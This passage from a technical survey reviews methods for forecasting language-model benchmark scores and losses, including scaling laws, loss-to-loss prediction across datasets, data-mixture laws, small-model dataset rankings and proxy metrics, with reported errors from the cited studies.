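In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attributed the two-step method's larger errors to errors in the loss forecast that grew when converted into accuracy.

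Bhagia and colleagues' one-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average, which seems to contradict that result, but their task was much harder. Their 7-billion-parameter target model used roughly 80 times the compute of their largest small model. It was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, while the small models had at most 200. Krajewski and colleagues kept to 20 tokens per parameter in their main test and extrapolated a much shorter distance.

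Another formula has separate terms for model size and data, so the ratio between them can vary. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs that had either more compute than the runs used to fit it or a higher ratio (160).

The choice of runs also helped, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the main formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, excluding lower scores as noisy. They warned that forecasts are unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they changed the training data to C4, the formula still fitted eight tasks well, but the models scored at chance on code and math. A developer therefore can't assume that the same benchmarks will be predictable with different training data.

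### Adding the length of the prompt

A model's score also depends on how many solved examples the tester puts in the prompt. Forecasts based only on compute ignore this. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added prompt length to the formula. With some constants combined, it is

score = [1 − exp(−a·C^α)] × [1 − exp(−b·n^β)] × penalty

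where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The penalty is close to 1 if the prompt fits within the model's limit, and it drops quickly toward 0 if the prompt is too long.

Because the formula multiplies the two brackets, a strong model gains more from a longer prompt than a weak one does. If the compute bracket is 0.6 and extra examples raise the prompt bracket from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.54. If the compute bracket is only 0.2, the same examples raise the score from 0.10 to 0.18.

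Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2, made by giving the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models six prompt-length limits each. They used 65,500 test cases with up to 511 solved examples per prompt. The average error was 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation (with BLEU on a scale of 100). These are errors on the data used for fitting, so they are weak evidence of how well the formula forecasts. In a better test, the researchers withheld all results for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens from the fitting. The errors were 1.7 points on arithmetic, 6.7 on common sense and 0.6 on translation.

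The evidence about compute is much weaker. Raising the prompt limits added less than 0.2% to the training compute, so the 12 models cover only two levels of compute, about a factor of two apart. Two levels are enough to set a and α, but not to check whether the curve has the right shape.

A real test of the formula came from five other models, where its reported errors averaged about 4 points on arithmetic, 9 on common sense and 4 on translation. The largest error was for Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher than predicted on common sense. The formula seems useful for estimating how longer prompts will affect a known model's performance, but I would not rely on it to compare model families.

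### Learning from past curves

The critics Hu, Lourie and Cho wrote *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with two other researchers. They concluded that no single formula could describe so many kinds of curve, so they trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to learn the patterns from earlier training runs.

NeuNeu predicts a model's accuracy later in a training run from its scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. For instance, if accuracy was 50% and then 60% one unit of compute later, NeuNeu might have to predict accuracy after another five units. Its training data was 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 runs. The runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets.

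They tested it on four kinds of unfamiliar material:

- runs with a new random seed
- runs on C4, which they had left out of the training data
- other model families, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture
- 13 tasks withheld from training

In each test, NeuNeu used the first 20% of a run to predict the scores in the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves relating loss to accuracy. It also did better on the withheld tasks than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. Given two runs, it picked the one with the higher final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

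NeuNeu forecasts a range as well as a single score. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. It still did poorly on BoolQ, where its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the task's average.

The comparison with logistic curves gave each method an advantage. The logistic curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. NeuNeu used early scores from the run it was predicting, which the logistic curves did not. A version of NeuNeu with no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning how accuracy curves usually continue. A baseline that repeats the latest score would have helped, since many scores change little late in training.

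### Are the critics and defenders measuring the same thing?

Mostly they are not, as their test designs show:

| | Models | How far ahead | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Existing experiments on several datasets | No forecast | Shape of each task's curve |
| Epoch AI | Many developers' models | 10 times the compute | Error on whole benchmarks and single tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | One controlled recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Error on each of 12 benchmarks |
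| Montgomery and colleagues | Llama 2, then other families | Up to about 13 times the compute | Error on three groups of tasks |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Mostly one set of runs, then other families | The last 80% of a run | Error on each of 66 tasks |

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes task forecasts as generally noisy but often reliable when developers control the training recipe. That distinction explains some of the disagreement, particularly the different trends on CommonsenseQA. It doesn't fully explain the 39% figure, because Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves even when the training and validation data stayed the same.

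The choice of tasks probably matters as much. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and ignored scores near chance, while Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which small models had learned little. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would apply the Apple formula to all 46 tasks, hold out the largest models and report every error. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect an error of two points on a well-behaved benchmark with a fixed training recipe and a modest increase in compute, but not on a task picked at random.

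A developer who only wants to improve a model's design may not need to forecast task performance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two transformer designs that place normalization, a stabilizing step, at different points in the network. On several tasks, models with the same loss had similar accuracy whichever design they used, so the developer could choose the design that reached a given loss with less compute. This works only if the training data stays the same, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

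## Can a forecast be carried from one dataset to another?

A developer who has fitted a scaling law on one dataset would normally have to train a new series of small models to fit one on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a way to reuse most of the earlier work. They fit a simple curve that relates the losses of equally large models trained on the two datasets, which takes only a few new runs.

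### Where the curve comes from

Suppose that on each dataset the avoidable part of the loss, above a floor of E₀ or E₁, shrinks as a power of training compute C:

L₀ − E₀ = a₀/C^p and L₁ − E₁ = a₁/C^q

Solving the first equation for C and putting the result into the second gives

L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where κ = q/p and K = a₁/a₀^κ

This relation doesn't include compute, so the loss on one dataset directly predicts the loss on the other. With the invented constants E₀ = 1.7, E₁ = 1.0, K = 0.8 and κ = 1.1, a loss of 2.7 on the first dataset corresponds to 0.8 × 1.0^1.1 + 1.0 = 1.80 on the second, and a loss of 2.2 corresponds to 0.8 × 0.5^1.1 + 1.0 ≈ 1.37.

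This derivation treats compute as a single quantity. If model size N and training tokens D vary separately, the standard scaling law does not translate exactly, because raising A/N^α + B/D^β to the power κ does not give another sum of the same form. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used a different law:

L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

Raising the bracketed part to a further power changes only the constants, so the best model size for a given compute budget must be the same on every dataset. Separate fits to six datasets roughly agreed, with the best size growing as compute to the power 0.50 to 0.52. But fitting the standard law to the same runs gave exponents of 0.45 for code and 0.50 for web text, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of formula.

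### Three kinds of prediction

The same curve can connect different pairs of losses:

| Prediction | Models | Known loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to training | Two of equal size, trained on equally many tokens of different data | Training loss on the old data | Training loss on the new data |
| Training to test | One | Its training loss | Its loss on a test or on other text |
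| Test to test | Two of equal size, trained on equally many tokens of different data | The old model's loss on a test | The new model's loss on the same test |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six datasets: FineWeb and SlimPajama (mostly web text), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), SmolLM Corpus (a mixture), ProofPile 2 (mathematics and science) and StarCoder (program code). They also measured loss on the correct answers to 11 downstream tasks, including HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and parts of MMLU. To check extrapolation, they trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting.

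The training-to-training curves extrapolated well to the large models, even between English and code. Across all dataset pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. A κ near 1 means that losses on very different data fall toward their floors at similar rates.

Curves that relate training loss to test loss bend more. For models trained on FineWeb, which contains little or no code, each further drop in training loss brought a smaller drop in loss on StarCoder. On many downstream tasks, the drops grew larger instead. In the fit from FineWeb-Edu to ARC-Easy, lowering the training loss from 2.97 to 2.47 lowers the task loss by 1.03, and lowering the training loss by another 0.25 lowers the task loss by a further 0.81. The researchers suggested that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training data, which models learn late.

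The floor of a test loss, meaning the lowest loss that unlimited training would reach, also depends on the training data. On HellaSwag, the fitted floor was 2.12 for FineWeb-Edu, which contains educational web pages, and 2.48 for StarCoder, which contains code. If those estimates are right, no amount of compute would let a model trained only on StarCoder match the lowest HellaSwag loss that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu could reach.

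### Translating an old law or fitting a new one

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two ways to get a scaling law for a new dataset when a developer has only eight runs on it but 88 on an old one. The first was to fit a law to the eight runs alone. The second was to fit the training-to-training curve to the eight runs, then use that curve to translate the old dataset's law to the new dataset.

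They then measured how well each law fit the results of all 88 models they had trained on the new dataset. The translated laws had an average R² between 0.986 and 0.991, depending on the new dataset, almost the same as laws fitted to all 88 runs. The laws fitted to eight runs ranged from 0.450 to 0.975. Eight runs are very few for a formula with five constants, while the translation has only three to fit (K, κ and the new floor). But the old runs covered the same range of sizes as the test models, so this result doesn't show how well a translated law extrapolates beyond that range.

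The researchers tested extrapolation by predicting the test loss of the 3.3-billion-parameter models. They assumed the developer already had eight small runs on the new data and a model of the larger size trained on FineWeb-Edu. The table gives relative errors, averaged over the other five datasets.

| Test | From old training loss | From old test loss | From compute, new runs only | New scaling law | Assume no change |
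|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and math | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 11.5% |

Predicting from the old model's training loss is the safest choice here, but it is only modestly better than fitting a simple curve to the eight new runs. On the science and math questions, the simple curve did slightly better. Predicting from the old model's test loss was best on HellaSwag and very poor on the humanities questions. Test losses are noisy, and this method has noise in both the known loss and the predicted one.

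Floor estimates are another weak point, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspected that bad ones caused many of their failures. Their floor for ARC-Easy was 0.07, which implies a probability of about 93% for each correct token. That probability seems too high for answers that could be worded in several ways. ARC-Easy also had the largest errors for most of the methods.

Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem when comparing two transformer designs. If each design had its own floor, placing normalization after the residual connection eventually came out ahead in the extrapolated curves, but if both shared a floor, placing it before each sublayer remained more efficient.

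### Which changes move the curve?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of the training setup determine the relation between losses. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and always compared two losses of the same model.

When loss on downstream tasks is plotted against loss on general text, checkpoints from one training setup fall along a line. More training moves a model down the line. Researchers changed one factor in the setup, trained new models from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same line. If they did, the factor did not affect how loss on general text translates into task loss. To test data, tokenizer or architecture, they compared models that matched on the other two.

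Changing the pretraining data shifted the line substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset, The Pile, shifted it slightly. The tokenizer and architecture had small effects. Model size, context length (how much text a model can take in at once), learning rate, learning rate schedule and weight decay had almost no effect.

These results come from models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which is a very different design.

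| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, but their task losses differed by 0.74. Switching from Llama to Mamba changed the task loss by at most 0.16. Most of the gap between the two datasets came from MMLU, where Llama's loss was 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so the better dataset depends on the task.

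Changing one factor and retraining gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished models from different developers, which usually differ in many ways at once. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not train every combination, so they filled gaps with other developers' models. In the tokenizer comparison, some of these models fell noticeably off the expected line. Those models also used weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. The researchers suspected that this explained the difference but did not test it.

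A factor can matter a great deal without moving the line. For example, a badly chosen learning rate may leave a model much higher on the same line after the same amount of training. The result doesn't cover every training method, and the researchers mention one that gradually adds layers to the model and seems to change how loss translates into accuracy.

### Forecasts for mixtures of data

Developers usually combine several data sources, so they need forecasts for mixtures they have never tried. A single average loss can hide a mixture's effects on different kinds of text. If more code in the training data lowers loss on code by 0.2 and raises loss on English by 0.2, the equally weighted average of the two stays the same, but scores on coding and reading tests will probably change.

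Chen and colleagues therefore extended their two-step method to use several losses. They mixed general text with code and, for each of five kinds of validation text, fitted

loss = c × (G + P)^x × G^y × P^z

where G is the compute spent on general text and P the compute spent on program code. (The formula breaks down for a mixture with no code, because P^z is then zero or infinite.) A small neural network with three hidden units then converts the five losses into a benchmark score.

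The researchers fitted the method to models with 120 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on data that was 0 to 50% code, and to one 3-billion-parameter model with 30% code. For 3B models with other shares of code and a 7B model with 30%, the forecasts were within 10% of the actual score on most of the six benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, they were off by 20% to 30%. TriviaQA scores rose from below 12 to over 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had almost no models in that range. The 7B model had the same share of code as the 3B model used for fitting, so it tested the forecasts at a larger size but not for a new mixture at that size.

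The forecasts helped choose a mixture for 1B models. They put the best share of code at 1% for RACE, a reading test, and 22% for ARC. Models trained with those shares beat models trained with any of the six shares in the original experiments. When every model was trained on the same mixture, however, the extended method did much worse than using a single loss. The five losses then rise and fall together, so using all of them adds little information and more chances for error.

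Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the mixture to the standard scaling law:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the sources' shares of the mixture. If only one source matters, with C = 10 and γ = 0.5, raising its share from 4% to 25% cuts the second term from 0.50 to 0.20. In this additive version, the best mixture is the same at every scale. A joint version also lets A and B depend on the mixture, so the best shares can change as models grow.

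The researchers fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using seven data sources, then predicted losses for 3B and 7B models trained on new mixtures. The additive law's errors ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia and averaged 1.39%, while the joint law's averaged 1.30%. The small runs used for fitting took about four times as much compute in total as the 7B run. In other experiments, 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit.

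More recent evidence suggests that the best mixture does change with scale. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, fitted a law in which model size and mixture interact, and converted more than 200 validation losses into benchmark scores. As models grew, the recommended share of knowledge data rose and the shares of math and code fell. They tested the recommended mixture on a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. Its weighted average score was 53.2%, compared with 52.6% for a mixture chosen with the laws of Shukor and colleagues and 49.6% for the best human-designed one. The 0.6-point lead over the earlier laws could be noise.

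In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) argue that one source's share of the training data affects loss on another because the sources compete for the model's limited capacity. Sources share basic skills such as grammar but differ in their rarer, specialized ones. If code becomes a larger part of the data, more of its rare skills become worth learning, and they take up capacity that would have gone to the other sources. Dai and Zheng's law based on this idea has 85 constants for 17 sources, compared with 595 for an additive law. On mixtures held out from a set of 64 models with 1 billion parameters each, its average error was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the additive law.

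Most mixture laws also assume an unlimited supply of each source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied what happens when one source runs out. If a developer has 50 million German tokens and gives German 5% of a 10-billion-token run, the model trains on each German token ten times. In more than 2,000 runs, the best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual limit of about four for a dataset used alone. Fresh text from the other source delays overfitting. In their law, each repetition of a token counts for less than the last, so the best share for a scarce source can be smaller than under a law that counts every pass as new data.

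### The remaining step to accuracy

Loss-to-loss curves predict a loss, which the forecaster still has to convert into a score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models closely followed the expected loss curve on ARC-Challenge, even though their accuracy never rose above chance.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found it hard to predict accuracy directly from training loss, partly because the relation differed for each pretraining dataset. When they plotted accuracy against loss on the correct answers, models from all six datasets fell roughly on one trend for each task. A developer who changes the pretraining data may therefore be able to keep using the same conversion from loss on the correct answers to accuracy. Reusing it is riskier for weak models, because the datasets may follow different trends at high losses on SciQ and HellaSwag.

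## Which facts about data and design improve a forecast?

Two models with the same size and number of training tokens can still score very differently because one had better data or a better design. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information about data and design improves a forecast.

### What the records of 92 open models add

The researchers collected 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They used only base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. For each model they recorded:

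- its architecture, such as the number of layers, the type of normalization and the way it encodes word order
- its training data, including the number of tokens and the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works, academic text and English
- features of the text it writes, such as the share that resembles web pages and the frequency of question words

The last group helps because many developers don't publish their data mixture. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and another language model sorted them by type. For models with public training data, the share of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data, but the correlation for books was only 0.37.

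For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted boosted trees, the method NLPerf used on older experiment records. They started with model size and token count as features, then kept adding whichever other feature cut the error most. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for models left out of the fitting.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median | Size and tokens | With added features | Relative gain |
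|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 10.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |

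The added features improved forecasts on every benchmark, but the gain was only 3% on MathQA, a set of math problems. Model size and token count still account for most of the reduction in error. On ARC Challenge, they cut the error by 8.9 points, and the other features cut it by another 0.7.

The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful additions to the forecast. When code made up more than about 20 to 25% of the data, the trees predicted higher scores on HumanEval and lower scores on language tests such as LAMBADA. Models that wrote more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. Apart from size, architecture added little to the forecasts, although the type of normalization and the encoding of word order improved them on some benchmarks.

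These gains may be somewhat overstated. Random splits have the same weakness here as on BIG-bench, since the collection includes nearly identical models, such as Pythia models trained with and without duplicate documents. The researchers also seem to have chosen the features based on prediction error on the same 92 models. Because decision trees cannot extrapolate, the results don't carry over to models larger than those in the collection.

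### Why these associations don't prove cause

Developers did not assign data mixtures to these models at random. If those who use 20% code also tend to filter their web text more strictly, the trees may attribute to the code an improvement that came from the filter. The forecast will still be good for new models whose developers have the same habits, but it will be too optimistic for a developer who adds code without the stricter filter.

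Developers are also more likely to release models that turned out well, and no correction can account for the ones they didn't release. Liu and colleagues did correct for one form of this bias, in which the noisiest results look the most impressive. After that correction, the effects of architecture were small, at about 1.5 points for one popular way of encoding word order and 2.3 points for one type of normalization.

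To check the associations, the researchers trained 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, varying only the data mixture. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% lowered the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.53 to 1.35 and raised the loss on LAMBADA from 3.41 to 3.42. Raising it to 30% lowered the HumanEval loss only slightly further, to 1.33. These results support the trade-off found with the trees. The analysis had also suggested that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone, but no run used less than 10%.

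The evidence on web text is weaker. Raising its share from 30% to 90% lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 28.9% to 28.0%. With 817 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Is a task easier if it resembles the training data?

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared two training datasets, the Pile and C4, with downstream benchmarks to test whether models do better on tasks that resemble their training data.

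The researchers first kept the task the same and changed the language. Pythia-6.9B, trained on the mostly English Pile, classified posts by whether they came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. The researchers translated the posts into several languages and measured each version's similarity to the Pile by comparing token frequencies. The English posts were the most similar, and the model classified them most accurately. Accuracy tended to fall as the researchers translated a larger share of each post. A second task, which already had versions in many languages, showed the same pattern.

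The pattern disappeared across different tasks. On BIG-bench Lite, a small selection of BIG-bench tasks, the researchers tried six measures of similarity to the training data, based on word pairs, numerical representations of meaning, and perplexity. They tested three models, two of them both with and without examples in the prompt. None of the 30 correlations between similarity and score was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Within a task, the questions that Pythia got right were no closer to their nearest document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Different measures also identified different tasks as the most similar.

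Another experiment by Yauney and colleagues suggests why. It used posts from the same forum, but the task was to predict whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as before, yet accuracy was no better than chance. Similarity measures reflect a text's words and subject, but not how hard the question about it is.

The results don't rule out a weaker relation between similarity and performance. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and correcting for 30 tests makes moderate correlations hard to detect. The strongest correlation (−0.67) was in the expected direction. Flan-T5, a model trained on many tasks, scored lower where word pairs differed more from C4. Yauney and colleagues suggested changing the training data to test whether similarity causes better performance.

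Researchers at Apple later ran such an experiment, reported in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to each benchmark example and scored each document by its best rank across all the examples. They then trained a lightweight classifier to recognize the top tenth, used it to score the whole collection, and trained language models on the best-scoring 10% of the text. The examples came from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the test questions.

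The table gives the scores of models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The models differ only in the benchmark the researchers used to choose the training data.

| Data chosen to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

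Training on data similar to TriviaQA gave a TriviaQA score more than three times as high as training on data similar to HellaSwag. This is compatible with the earlier null result, because Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks for one model, so differences in difficulty could hide any effect of similarity. Comparing datasets for one task keeps the difficulty fixed. A forecaster can therefore use similarity to guess which dataset will suit a task, but not which of two tasks a model will score higher on.

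Models trained on data chosen for all ten benchmarks needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute to reach the same average score as models trained on the best existing filtered datasets. But in a larger training run, models trained on the chosen data averaged 44.2 on tasks from 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for models trained on data from a standard filter.

### Ranking datasets with small models

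Ranking datasets is easier than predicting exact scores. To study such rankings, Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 data recipes. The recipes include well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter filters or without code. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 training tokens per parameter.

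The simplest method is to train one small model per recipe, rank the recipes by average score on ten multiple-choice tests, and assume the order holds for large models. With 150-million-parameter models, this method ordered about 80% of recipe pairs correctly. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. The small models therefore need only about 2% of the compute of the large ones.

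Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws fitted to several model sizes, and none gave more accurate decisions between recipes than comparing them at a single size with the same compute. Scaling laws can predict that one recipe will overtake another, but fitting the curve adds errors that may cancel this benefit.

Some tests predict how large models will rank the recipes much better than others. Very small models ranked the recipes well on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed far more compute and BoolQ was almost useless. Replacing accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer helped on several tests. With 0.01% of the large models' compute, this measure ordered more than 80% of pairs of recipes correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests, but it failed on two math tests. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, accuracy became the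 better predictor, plausibly because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to tell in advance which tests to trust. For each test they calculated

signal-to-noise ratio = (highest score − lowest score) / standard deviation over the last checkpoints

The scores come from small models trained on different recipes, and the standard deviation is calculated within each training run and then averaged. If scores range from 30 to 36 and the average standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.5 points, the ratio is 12. The researchers also divide both the range and the standard deviation by an average score, but these divisions nearly cancel out. Across the tests, the ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of pairs ordered correctly. Neither the range nor the noise alone predicted that share well.

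### How the learning rate can change the winner

DataDecide compares data recipes under the same training settings, but a developer would tune the settings for the chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the choice of settings can change which dataset produces the better model. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did so at a slightly higher rate.

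A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is roughly

−aη + bη²/2

where a measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction, and b measures the harm from stepping too far. Take an invented dataset A with a = 1.0 and b = 8, and a dataset B with a = 0.8 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B wins.

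Wang and colleagues therefore suggested training the small models with a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. They used the 125-million-parameter model to predict how 23 recipes would rank on a billion-parameter model with settings tuned separately for each recipe. With a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. These rankings are by loss on the Pile, and rankings by task score may differ.

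### Scoring models on expert solutions

Small models often fail hard problems completely, which leaves no differences in accuracy to compare. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* avoids this problem by measuring how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. This takes one pass through the network and doesn't require the model being tested to solve the problem itself.

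At each token, the method computes a measure m, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest. It then takes a weighted average:

score = sum of (w × m) / sum of w

The weight w can be larger for common tokens, for rare tokens or where the model is uncertain. Suppose a solution has three tokens with frequencies of 6%, 3% and 1%, and the model's top five predictions include the first and third. Weighting by frequency gives a top-five accuracy of (0.06 + 0.01)/0.10 = 0.70. Combining ten measures with eight weightings gives 80 such proxy metrics.

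The frequency-weighted top-five score performed best on DataDecide. It ordered more than 85% of recipe pairs correctly using models with 4 million parameters, which took about 1/100,000 of the large models' compute. Ranking by test accuracy needed about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The score has a smaller advantage over methods that are better than test accuracy. For example, ranking by the probability of the correct answer already worked on several tests with 1/10,000 of the large models' compute. The researchers also chose the score from 80 metrics after seeing the results on these 25 recipes, so it may do less well on new ones.

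In a second experiment, the researchers ranked 18 finished models from six families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They learned a weighted combination of the 80 metrics from a sample of the models' scores on four benchmarks, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.54 for the best single metric selected the same way. Developers need some benchmark scores to learn such a combination.

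The metrics also helped predict accuracy late in a training run. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B, the researchers fitted curves relating a proxy metric to accuracy on ten tests. At 1.4 million steps, the proxy curves had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. The proxy curves had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, their error was 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact.

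This comparison appears to use the true final values of the proxy and the loss, which a forecaster would not have. The researchers separately tested how well the proxy itself can be forecast on the six reasoning benchmarks. When they extended its curves to about four times the compute, the average error was 3% of the metric's range over training.

### Correcting a scaling law for the full training setup

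The standard scaling law predicts the same loss for every run with the same model size and token count, even if one has a badly chosen learning rate. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fitted the law to the best run at each combination of size and data. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict, from a run's full list of settings, how far its final loss will be from the law's prediction. If the law gives 2.800 and this predictor, called NCPL, predicts a difference of 0.024, the forecast is 2.824.

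The settings include the learning rate, batch size (how much text the model processes before each parameter update), architecture and optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters). The 3,225 runs in the training set came from two open projects and used models with at most 430 million parameters. The test runs used models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and up to ten times more compute than any run in the training set. The table gives the mean absolute error in loss on these larger models.

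| Method | Marin runs (many settings vary) | StepLaw runs (learning rate and batch size vary) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling law | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Boosted trees | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| NCPL | 0.017 | 0.022 |

NCPL's error was 30% lower than the plain scaling law's on the Marin runs and 49% lower on the StepLaw runs. It was 20% lower on Marin when each optimizer had its own scaling law. The comparison gives NCPL an advantage, because a law fitted to the best runs is bound to underestimate the loss of badly tuned ones. On Marin, boosted trees had a larger error than the plain law but ranked the runs much better, with a rank correlation of 0.92 compared with the law's 0.77.

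NCPL also learned how settings interact. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Strong weight decay hurts training with the common optimizer AdamW but helps with another, Lion. NCPL predicted this difference for models larger than those it had learned from. When Zhang and colleagues used it to choose learning rates and batch sizes, they got losses about as low as with a formula designed for that purpose. For the largest models, it tended to suggest learning rates that were too high, perhaps because small models work best with higher ones.

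The method predicts loss, not task scores. It also cannot forecast the effect of new data, because it identifies the training data only by the project a run came from and its records cover just two pretraining datasets.

A written description can cover changes that a list of settings leaves out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, trained models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of each change and the early results, and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in the code. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. But on ordinary loss curves, where the early results already reflected most of the effect of the design, adding descriptions and code gave no consistent benefit.

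## Can published scores replace new training runs?

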